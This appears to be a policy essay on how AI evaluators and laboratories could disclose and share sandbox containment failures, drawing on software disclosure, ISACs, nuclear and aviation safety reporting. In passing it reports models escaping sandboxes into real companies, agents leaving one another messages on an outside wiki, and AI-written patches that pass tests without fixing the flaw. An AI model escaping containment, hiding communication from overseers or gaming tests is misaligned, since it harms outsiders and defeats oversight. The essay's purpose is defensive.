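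AI can help write the fixes, but someone has to check those too. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading mid-2026 models to repair six complex flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the rest of the program working as before. They often repaired only some of the weak points or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better.

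Because of the backlog, someone who finds a flaw in a sandbox has reason to do more of the work before reporting it. A maintainer with 40 unread reports is more likely to act on one that shows the fault on a clean machine, lists the affected versions and includes a suggested fix that a person has tested.

### A flaw in a shared sandbox

AISI and OpenAI have shown how private reporting between an evaluator and a developer can work. From May 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI could see unfinished safeguards and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models. AISI made more than a dozen detailed reports and met with OpenAI's team about once a week. It attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI had strengthened them. Some reports led to changes in the product,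 and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules or trained its detectors.

CAISI separately found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. It reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In September, OpenAI described the types of weakness and its response, but left out the detail a reader would need to repeat the attacks. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work depended on in-depth access to the developers' systems.

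These reports were about safeguards and a product that OpenAI could repair itself. A flaw in a free sandbox would involve more people. Suppose the firm of six discovers during a hacking test that one setting in such a sandbox does not isolate the agent as described in its manual. Five laboratories and an unknown number of small evaluators use the sandbox.

The firm should first stop its test and save the logs where no agent can read them. It then has to find out whether the model used the flaw. If the model reached anyone outside, the firm should warn them the same day. It should also send full details privately to the sandbox's maintainers and to the developer whose model it was testing. Its contract with that developer should allow these reports, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise keep the other laboratories from hearing about the flaw.

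If the maintainers do not reply within two days, the firm could go to CERT/CC. Before publishing a flaw, CERT/CC generally shares it with anyone it trusts who can help fix it, often including makers whose products are not vulnerable. This could bring in engineers who know the underlying container software better than the sandbox's maintainers.

The laboratories should hear about a flaw in the sandbox by the next day, before a fix exists. In ordinary disclosure, most users hear last because they can do little without a fix and a warning might alert attackers. A laboratory can postpone its tests, so the warning need only name the sandbox, the setting and the kinds of test to stop. An industry body such as an ISAC, through which companies exchange security information, could help the warning reach users the maintainers don't know.

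Pausing the tests matters more than the exact deadline. Suppose the five laboratories together run 50 high-risk tests a week in the sandbox, and each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model finds the flaw and does damage outside. The chance of at least one such accident is 4.9% if testing continues for seven days, 27.5% if it continues for 45 days, and 47.4% if it continues for 90 days. A deadline that is reasonable for an office program would be reckless here unless the laboratories stop testing.

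Hacking tests that depend mainly on this sandbox should wait, but a test with a separate outer barrier could continue once someone has checked that barrier.

Project Zero's seven-day rule for flaws already under attack is probably the best rule to adopt, because small evaluators whom nobody can identify may still be running tests in the sandbox. After seven days, the firm and the maintainers would issue a public warning with either a fix or advice to change the setting or stop using the sandbox.

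| When | Who hears | What they learn | What happens to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | The maintainers and the developer of the model | Everything the firm knows | The firm stops its own test |
| Second day | The five laboratories | The affected setting and the tests to stop | They pause high-risk tests |
| Seventh day at the latest | Everyone | The same warning, with a fix or other advice | Small evaluators can pause or update |
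| 30 days after the fix | Everyone | The cause, the dates and how to check for the fault | Tests have resumed in sandboxes that passed a new check |

If the fix is ready early, the laboratories could install it a day before its public release. A longer head start would be risky, because the fix reveals the flaw and the laboratories are not the only users.

The final report should tell readers which versions had the flaw, how long it lasted, what kind of mistake caused it and whether any model used it. Working attack code should stay private even then, because some evaluators will not have updated and later models may read whatever the firm publishes.

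### A method has no fix and no owner

Sandboxes have few users, which makes some of this easier than it was for PHP. One person could phone five laboratories in a morning, and five laboratories are more likely to keep a secret than nearly 100 vendors. But publication speeds up repairs partly by embarrassing a maker in front of its customers, and Arora and colleagues studied software with far more customers than any sandbox has. If two volunteers maintain a free sandbox, a week of paid help from the laboratories may be more useful to them than a deadline.

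Maintainers increasingly use AI to check reports of flaws and write fixes, and they might give this work to the same model that the sandbox is supposed to contain. A person, and preferably a different model too, should check any fix that model writes.

The comparison is weakest for methods. A software maker can usually repair a flaw, and the details are then much safer to publish. With a good way of building a sandbox, there is no repair to wait for, and several organisations may have developed the method independently. A laboratory can put off publishing such a method indefinitely without breaking any rule. It could set a date to review whether the method still needs to be secret, but nobody outside could hold it to that date as Project Zero holds software makers to 90 days.

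Incident records fit the procedure better, because an incident has a date, an organisation responsible and usually a repair. If Irregular had followed a 45-day rule after notifying its customers at the end of July, Google's incidents would have become public in mid-September, only a few days before Google confirmed them. Publishing a notice within a week, a practice Project Zero is trying, would have made them public in early August.

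## What do industry information-sharing bodies teach?

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is an organisation through which companies in one industry warn each other about attacks and weaknesses. Its members usually pay for it and agree to keep what they learn confidential. Evaluators could set up a similar organisation to share flaws that are too dangerous to publish and near misses that they would otherwise keep to themselves.

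### How an ISAC handles a report

Suppose evaluators had an ISAC and the firm of six joined it. The firm would sign a membership agreement and pay a yearly fee based on its size. If it discovered that a sandbox it rented had an open internet connection, it could report this through the ISAC's private website, with or without its name. An analyst would check the report, remove details that could identify the firm, and warn the other members.

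The warning carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol. Red limits it to the people who took part in the exchange. Amber lets recipients share it within their own organisations and with clients who need it to protect themselves, while a stricter version of amber excludes clients. Green allows sharing within the wider security community but not on the open web, and clear removes all restrictions. An ISAC might at first label the faulty sandbox's name as amber, then release a general account as clear after the repair.

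The labels have no legal force of their own. They restrict only who may receive information, so the membership agreement has to cover how recipients use it. For example, it could forbid vendors from quoting a rival's incident report in a sales pitch.

Anonymity works better in a large group. A report attributed to "a medium-sized bank" could come from any of several hundred members, but only a handful of developers could have submitted one about an agent running on an unreleased model. Engineers at the other developers might guess which one it was.

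### The banks' ISAC

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up a centre for exchanging security information. Private companies owned most of the country's banks, power lines and telephone networks, so the government could not protect them by itself. Several industries set up their own information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). One of the first was the financial sector's FS-ISAC, which opened in 1999.

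FS-ISAC began with a small group of large firms and later added cheaper membership tiers for small ones. In the 2010s, annual fees ranged from a few hundred dollars to about $50,000. It now has thousands of members in more than 70 countries.

In September 2012, attackers began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic to make them unreachable. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's information-sharing body, raised its threat level, and banks exchanged details of the traffic and ways to block it so that banks not yet attacked could prepare. The banks were competitors, but they faced the same attackers, and a customer who could not reach one bank's website might have lost confidence in online banking altogether. Nobody has measured how much worse the attacks would have been without the exchange.

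FS-ISAC mostly shares short, urgent messages, such as a warning about a new attack and how to stop it. This format would suit a notice that a test environment has an open connection better than it would suit a sandbox design, which isn't urgent and which an evaluator may need weeks of help to use.

### Why members hold back

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each spend money to reduce their losses from security breaches. In the model, what one firm learns can also help the other. They proved that firms spend less on security when they share, because information from the other firm replaces some of their own work. Security may rise or fall, depending on how quickly extra spending stops being useful, but sharing leaves both firms better off.

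Sharing can still break down, as a simplified example shows. Suppose two laboratories would each spend $10 million a year on containment if they worked alone, and each can use a quarter of what the other produces. Each stops spending once its own work plus what it receives is worth $10 million.

| | Laboratory A spends | Laboratory B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $10 million | $10 million |
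| Both share | $8 million | $8 million |
| Only B shares | $7.5 million | $10 million |

Both laboratories save $2 million by sharing. But if B shares, A can save another $0.5 million by withholding its own findings. B then gains nothing by continuing, and if sharing costs it even a little, it will stop too. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn therefore concluded that a sharing group needs an incentive that prevents this free riding.

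A club can discourage members from withholding findings by threatening to expel them, which a free publisher can't do. Laboratory A would gain $0.5 million in the year it withheld its findings but, once expelled, would lose $2 million in every later year. This threat works only if the other members notice the withholding. They can tell when a laboratory never contributes a design, but they can't easily tell whether a laboratory that reports no near misses actually had any.

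The laboratories in the example are equally safe in all three rows, so sharing saves members money but does not better protect outsiders. Any club whose members bear only part of the harm from a failure has this weakness.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding competition for customers. In their model, two firms sell rival products, choose how much to spend on security and how much security information to share, and then set their prices. Better security attracts customers, but sharing is risky because news of a breach may leak. Sharing and spending reinforce each other. Firms gain more from sharing when their products are close substitutes, partly because stronger demand for both eases the pressure to cut prices. Large firms gain more than small ones.

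The models give different results for spending because they are based on different reasons for it. Buyers of a testing service care about containment, so Gal-Or and Ghose's model suits vendors such as Irregular. It suits the laboratories less well, since few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker tests it. Given the finding about size, the firm of six might need a large discount to make joining worthwhile.

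### A free system that lost its users

The US government's cyber security agency, CISA, runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing. Since 2016, companies and public agencies have been able to connect their computers to the service, which passes on technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server.

In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, found that participation had dropped to its lowest level since 2017. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. A major cause was that a federal agency stopped supplying them because of security concerns, after having provided many of them. The inspector general also criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. A 2020 inspection had found that many indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

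The system was free, so price can't explain this decline. It depended heavily on one contributor and sent recipients long lists with little explanation. A club of evaluators could easily have the first problem if a single laboratory supplied most of its reports. It would be better at explaining them, because analysts can't discuss a million addresses the way they can discuss ten reports a month.

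### The legal protection and its expiry date

A company's lawyers may object to sharing information that its engineers want to share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses several of their concerns. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing signs of attack and defensive measures for security purposes, as long as they follow its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It also shields this sharing from competition law. Information that companies give the government under the Act is exempt from public records requests, and regulators generally cannot use it to take action against the company that supplied it.

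The Act would probably cover some knowledge about containment. Its definition of a threat indicator includes security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control, so a report about a flaw in a sandbox should qualify. A network barrier could count as a defensive measure. A rule about who may stop a test, or an account of how a badly written task led an agent to do something unintended, doesn't fit either definition well.

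Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, which ended in September 2025. It has since lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). When the Act lapses, information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected, but any new information they share is not.

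*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a letter in which 35 business groups asked for the Act to be renewed for another ten years. The House of Representatives included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it comes with limits on CISA, which he accuses of threatening free speech. His objection has little to do with information sharing, but a laboratory drafting a sharing agreement still cannot rely on the Act lasting until January.

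### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

Two older safety bodies have better records of getting people to admit mistakes. Both followed accidents that a shared near miss might have prevented.

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation at first but recovered without serious damage. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached them. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

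The US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team watches the operators for about two weeks and grades the plant. INPO keeps the report from the public but discusses the grades with the chief executives of all the companies at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. The operators' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and uses the grades in setting premiums.

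The political scientist Joseph Rees (1994) called his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because the nuclear companies knew that one more accident could close every plant in the country. AI laboratories are in a similar but milder position. OpenAI's failure in July disrupted testing at Anthropic within days.

Confidential pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after finding that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a severe report, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO seems to have needed the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns after the 1980s, but the regulator had also become stricter,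 so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

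The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting such near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA accounts of what went wrong. Analysts read each report, call the sender if anything is unclear, then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. The FAA does not use these reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will usually find the pilot at fault but impose no penalty, provided that the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents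 or crimes.

NASA has received more than two million reports. It sends alerts about urgent hazards and publishes edited reports in a database that anyone can search. The reports show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because people choose whether to send them.

| | FS-ISAC | INPO | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provides the information | Member firms | Plant operators and visiting inspectors | Individual staff |
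| Protection | Anonymity and confidentiality | Confidentiality | Anonymity and relief from penalties |
| Pressure to take part | Little beyond the value of the warnings | Insurance, embarrassment among peers, a regulator | None, but reporting can save a licence |
| What the public learns | Selected warnings | Very little | Edited reports and alerts |

In both safety bodies, it took more than confidentiality to make members candid. Pilots report because staying silent is riskier for them than reporting, and because the people who read the reports cannot punish them. Nuclear operators have less choice, since inspectors from other plants will probably find the problem anyway. Speaking up also gets pilots a waived penalty and gets operators advice from people who have run a reactor.

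A body for AI evaluations could borrow from both. An engineer who saw the early warning signs at OpenAI, for example, could have reported them in confidence to a neutral body, without the company having to admit anything. Only someone with the power to punish could promise leniency, though, and no regulator licenses evaluation staff as the FAA licenses pilots. Employers could instead promise not to discipline people for such reports. Visiting engineers from other evaluators would catch some problems that nobody reports, but they would also see a competitor's live configuration.

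### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in July 2023, is the closest thing the leading laboratories have to an ISAC. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, after about a year of work with their experts and lawyers on its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

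The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is weaknesses that could compromise a leading model's safety, security or intended functioning, such as ways around its safeguards. The second is threats, meaning attempts to steal or manipulate models. The third is capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking and acting autonomously. Members may use this information for nine purposes, including evaluations, incident response and monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the Forum kept the scope narrow so that the information would reach the teams working on each problem.

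This scheme covers containment only in part. A laboratory could report a model's escape from a sandbox as a capability of concern. But the Forum's published examples of weaknesses all concern attacks on models and their safeguards, not the environments in which companies test them. A laboratory may improve its sandbox using what others send, but the agreement does not call for anyone to share a sandbox design.

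The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had exchanged improved safety protocols, security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements at member firms. It does not give the number of reports or name any of the improvements, so outsiders cannot judge how candid members are with each other.

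Events in the summer of 2026 tested the Forum's agreement. It was more than a year old when Anthropic found that its models had broken into real companies, and Irregular's four customers were all Forum members. Yet OpenAI heard about the shared fault from Irregular, which was not a member. The members may also have talked privately, but the news seems to have spread faster from Irregular to its customers than through the Forum.

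### An AI-ISAC and the duty to report

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. The plan set no opening date. According to TechInformed, OpenAI was still asking for something similar in April 2026, a real-time hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could exchange threat information and deploy urgent defences.

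An AI-ISAC along these lines would mostly warn companies about attackers who use AI or attack AI systems. It could also send out a warning about a faulty sandbox, but few of its members would be evaluators. They might do better with their own section, where reports would not get lost among hundreds of alerts about fraud and ransomware.

The key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 end with a reporting stage, in which an organisation should coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also advise evaluators to set up a channel for receiving incident reports from outsiders, which would have helped Hugging Face find out whom to call.

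The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident but did not become one. By that definition, the messages OpenAI's agents left for one another in May were at least a near miss. None of the three steps is specifically about telling other evaluators, who are the most likely to have the same fault.

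The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from official reporting. It argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses better, and that companies will share less if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. The aviation system supports this view, since it protects reports of near misses but not of accidents. The argument is weaker once a model has harmed an outsider. The victim needs to know, and a company should not be able to keep a break-in confidential just because it told its competitors first.

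### What competitors may discuss

Laboratories sometimes cite competition law as a reason to be cautious about sharing. US law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, and meetings about safety could become a cover for fixing prices or delaying products. But in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 wrote much of this reassurance into law.

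The risk depends on what the laboratories do with the information. They can tell one another that a sandbox has a flaw and how to fix it, but they should not discuss what they pay for the sandbox or when their next models will be ready. If they agree to stop hiring the sandbox's vendor, they could face a claim that they organised a boycott. Each laboratory can instead read the same incident report and decide separately whether to keep hiring the vendor.

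Companies that agree to slow down are in a harder position under antitrust law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to delay new capabilities for safety counts as ordinary cooperation or needs special protection. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption in July for laboratories that share threat information. Mills also reports that critics see such proposals as partly a way to strengthen large companies against smaller rivals. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than this debate suggests.

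Miller's view is convincing for containment, because a warning about a sandbox flaw does not restrict anyone's output or prices, and the laboratories signed the Forum's agreement without an exemption. A group that admitted only the largest companies and gave them a lasting advantage would be easier to challenge, which is another reason to include small evaluators.

### OpenAI's promise to bring everyone together

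On 4 August 2026, after the failures at AISI and Irregular, OpenAI promised to convene national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories "in the coming weeks" to strengthen shared practices for dangerous tests. This was the right group to convene, because two of the three failures involved an evaluator outside the Forum.

By early December there was no public sign that the meeting had taken place, though OpenAI had held other gatherings and talks. On 3 September it hosted 300 security leaders at an event about giving critical infrastructure companies access to its tools, according to Sabin's *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday* (2026). Twelve days later OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

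That body may eventually do part of what OpenAI promised. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027. Their model is FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms and can fine or expel them. FINRA answers to a government regulator, but the laboratories plan to start their body without government oversight and have not said what powers it would have. INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests that the lack of government oversight would be a serious weakness.

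Three laboratories writing a standard is also different from the meeting OpenAI described. Evaluators and institutes know things that the laboratories don't, such as how a misunderstanding with a customer looks to the tester. OpenAI may have consulted them privately, but evaluators who were not invited would then have no written account of what was discussed.

### Who stays outside

The firm of six could not currently join the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies, and to build further channels to governments and others as needed. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Small evaluators could benefit from these tools, but the Forum does not plan to start with them.

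The public has even less access, as Google's seven weeks of silence showed. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI apparently knew for months before disclosing that its agents had used an old German-language wiki as a message board. OpenAI didn't need an information-sharing body to keep this secret, but such a body can make companies more comfortable with delays, because a company that has told its peers may feel it has done its duty.

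Learning late about a containment failure can harm outsiders. A small evaluator may keep using a faulty setting, and the owner of a website that an agent has entered won't know to change a stolen password. Researchers also lack the records they need to work out which kinds of containment fail most often. The nuclear industry kept its plant reports private despite these drawbacks, but each American plant also had government inspectors on site who could act on what they saw, and AI evaluators have no equivalent inspectors.

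NASA's aviation reporting system shows that a body can protect the people who report incidents and still publish what they reported. A group of evaluators could likewise follow its restricted warnings with an edited public account once the problem is fixed. A group of six laboratories could not hide the source of every report as easily as NASA can, so it might combine several similar incidents in one account or leave out the model and the month. Some members would still worry that readers could guess the source, but a newspaper may expose an incident even if the laboratory doesn't report it.

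## Who would pay for open methods, and who should receive the restricted ones?

Editing an incident report for the public takes someone a few days. Engineers have to maintain a free sandbox for as long as people use it, and they need salaries even though the users pay nothing. Somebody also has to decide who may see material that is too dangerous to publish.

### Five ways to pay

Taxpayers, laboratories or customers could pay for open containment methods, and the choice affects whether anyone keeps a method up to date.

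| | Who pays | Who maintains the method | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public institute | Taxpayers | The institute's engineers | The government changes its priorities |
| Levy | Laboratories, in proportion to revenue | A body that the levy funds | The payers gain control of the body |
| Prize | A government or charity | Nobody, unless the prize covers upkeep | The winning design goes out of date |
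| Purchase of a vendor's rights | A government | The vendor under contract, or nobody | The government overpays for a weak product |
| Free code with paid support | Customers who want help | The company that sells the support | Rivals sell the same support, and the company closes its code |

The British government already pays for Inspect through AISI, so the evaluators who use it depend on one government's plans. The US government refocused CAISI on national security in 2025, as Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. A similar change at AISI could leave Inspect with few paid maintainers, although METR might take on some of the work.

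A levy would make the laboratories share the cost. If the five largest together took in $100 billion a year, a charge of 0.01% of revenue would raise $10 million, enough to build the system in the earlier pricing example. American drug companies have paid similar fees since 1992, when Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge them for reviewing new medicines. The agency hired more reviewers and made decisions much faster. But it negotiates its targets with the industry before Congress renews the fees every five years, and critics think this has brought it too close to the companies it regulates. Laboratories that paid for a shared sandbox would expect a say too. They might ask for features that suit their own training runs, while small evaluators need a version they can install in an afternoon.

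Prize sponsors can require contestants to publish their work. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid $4 million to the winner of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists had to release their systems as free software, and DARPA set aside another $1.4 million to integrate them into software that critical infrastructure relies on. Containment is harder to judge in a contest because stronger models keep arriving. A sponsor could therefore pay part of the prize at once and the rest in yearly instalments for as long as the design withstands new attacks.

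A government can also buy an invention and give it away. In 1839 France granted Louis Daguerre 6,000 francs a year and his late partner's son 4,000 for the daguerreotype, an early form of photography. It then published the process for anyone to use. But days earlier, Daguerre's agent had applied for a patent in England, where photographers had to pay for a licence. A government buying a sandbox would need to secure the rights in every country where evaluators work.

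In 1998, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a way to set the price. The government invites other companies to bid for the rights, uses the bids to estimate what the rights are worth, pays the owner somewhat more than that, and publishes the invention. In a few randomly chosen cases, it lets the highest bidder buy the rights instead, so companies have a reason to bid honestly. But few companies know enough about containment to bid, and the government would have as much trouble as any other buyer telling a good sandbox from a bad one. It should therefore attack the product with current models before paying. The contract should also include several years of the vendor's engineering time, because otherwise nobody on the government's staff will understand the code.

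A company can instead give away its code and charge for help with it. Red Hat did this with Linux, the free operating system, and IBM bought the company for $34 billion in 2019. Such a company has good reason to fix the code, because its own customers run it. However, a cloud company can sell the same code as a service without helping to fix it. HashiCorp, which made free programs for setting up cloud computers, changed its licence in 2023 to stop competitors from doing this. Some of its users then continued the last free version of its best-known program as OpenTofu, but they had to find new people to maintain it.

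Maintaining the methods will probably cost more than inventing them in the long run, so a one-time prize or purchase needs other funding as well. An institute or a levy can pay engineers every year, and support contracts can add to their income.

### What the seat belt proves

Companies may stop inventing safety methods if everyone expects them to give the results away. The usual counterexample is Volvo, where Nils Bohlin designed the three-point seat belt, which crosses both the chest and the hips. Volvo began fitting it in 1959, obtained an American patent in 1962 and, by its own account, let other car makers use the design for free.

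Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had already patented a three-point belt in 1955, though Bohlin's design was more practical. The free patent alone did not bring belts into use. Volvo had to collect evidence, including a 1967 study of 28,000 accidents in Sweden in which no belt wearer had died at speeds below about 60 miles an hour. American law required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, but only about one American driver in seven wore a belt in the early 1980s, before states began requiring it.

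Volvo kept investing in safety after it gave its seat belt design away. In 1970 it set up a team to investigate accidents, and in 1994 it introduced side airbags. It probably gave up a lot of money, because the American patent would have run until 1979. But Volvo made its money from cars, and a reputation for safety helped to sell them. AI laboratories are in much the same position. Irregular and Straiker are more like a company that makes only seat belts, which could not have afforded to give the design away.

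Software companies have made similar promises about patents. In 2005 IBM pledged not to enforce 500 of its patents against open-source software. *Opening Up Intellectual Property Strategy* (Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman, 2016) found that more start-ups released open-source products in markets where patents pledged this way were relevant. The pledge evidently did not stop IBM from inventing, since it kept receiving more new American patents than any other company until 2021. But IBM owned tens of thousands of patents and had chosen which ones to pledge.

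Pledges can also be unclear. In 2010 a company called TurboHercules wanted to sell services around free software that imitated IBM's mainframes, and IBM sent it a list of patents it might be infringing. Two of them were among the 500 IBM had pledged. After complaints, IBM said it would not use the pledged patents against any open-source software. A laboratory that makes such a pledge about containment should therefore state whether it covers evaluators who charge for their work. It should also publish working code, because permission to use an idea does little for someone who doesn't know how to build it.

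### Making vendors and laboratories share

Customers can write a duty to share information about faults into their contracts. European data protection law already requires a company that handles personal data for another company to report any breach to that company without undue delay. A contract for AI tests could go further and require the vendor to tell every customer that has used a faulty environment, within 24 hours, what the fault is and how to check for it. The vendor would not have to name the customer whose test exposed the fault. Irregular's warnings to its customers in July may have been voluntary.

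A clause like this would help the six-person firm in the earlier example even if the firm lacked the bargaining power to demand one, because a vendor that had promised a large laboratory it would warn all its customers would have to warn the firm too. But Irregular treated several break-ins as one underlying issue, and a vendor could use similar reasoning to report very little. The contract should therefore define a reportable failure as something both sides can see in the logs, such as any unapproved connection to an outside address.

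Hurel and colleagues also recommend incident-reporting clauses and liability protection for good-faith research. They would have evaluators tell the developer about a dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours. But these duties apply only between a developer and its evaluator, while a fault in a shared environment concerns every other customer too.

Governments could attach conditions to their testing. AISI, for example, could test a model only if the developer shares its incident records with other evaluators. This would put little pressure on developers while testing remains voluntary, because a developer that disliked the conditions could decline to be tested. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to British government testers in September 2026. A government has more influence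 as a customer, because a laboratory that wants a large public contract risks missing out on it by refusing the conditions.

Audits could enforce both kinds of duty. An auditor can ask whether the company warned others about its last failure. An auditor that works for several laboratories will also notice when two of them have the same fault, but it can warn the second only if its contract with the first allows this.

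### The accord of September 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. Its four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), though it leaves room for later legislation. Basu summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

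According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

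This could improve containment inside the six companies. Technical safety controls may well include sandboxes and network barriers, and other evaluators could learn from a detailed roadmap which measures a large laboratory considers necessary. But none of the dated commitments involves a company publishing its audit, sharing a method or warning anyone else about a failure. The accord also binds only its signatories, and Irregular and AISI are not among them.

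In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from strict rules about who may perform them. An auditor with no experience of hacking agents might confirm that a company has a written policy on internet access but never send a test connection.

### What assessors inside the laboratories may publish

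In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and so a much closer view than an ordinary auditor has. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that this includes company equipment and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information could help malicious people and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

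One of METR's first reports under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR may disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

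METR can still disagree with Anthropic under this arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), says that the four organizations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could do more harm than a redaction if an assessor finds a fault in a sandbox that other evaluators are still using.

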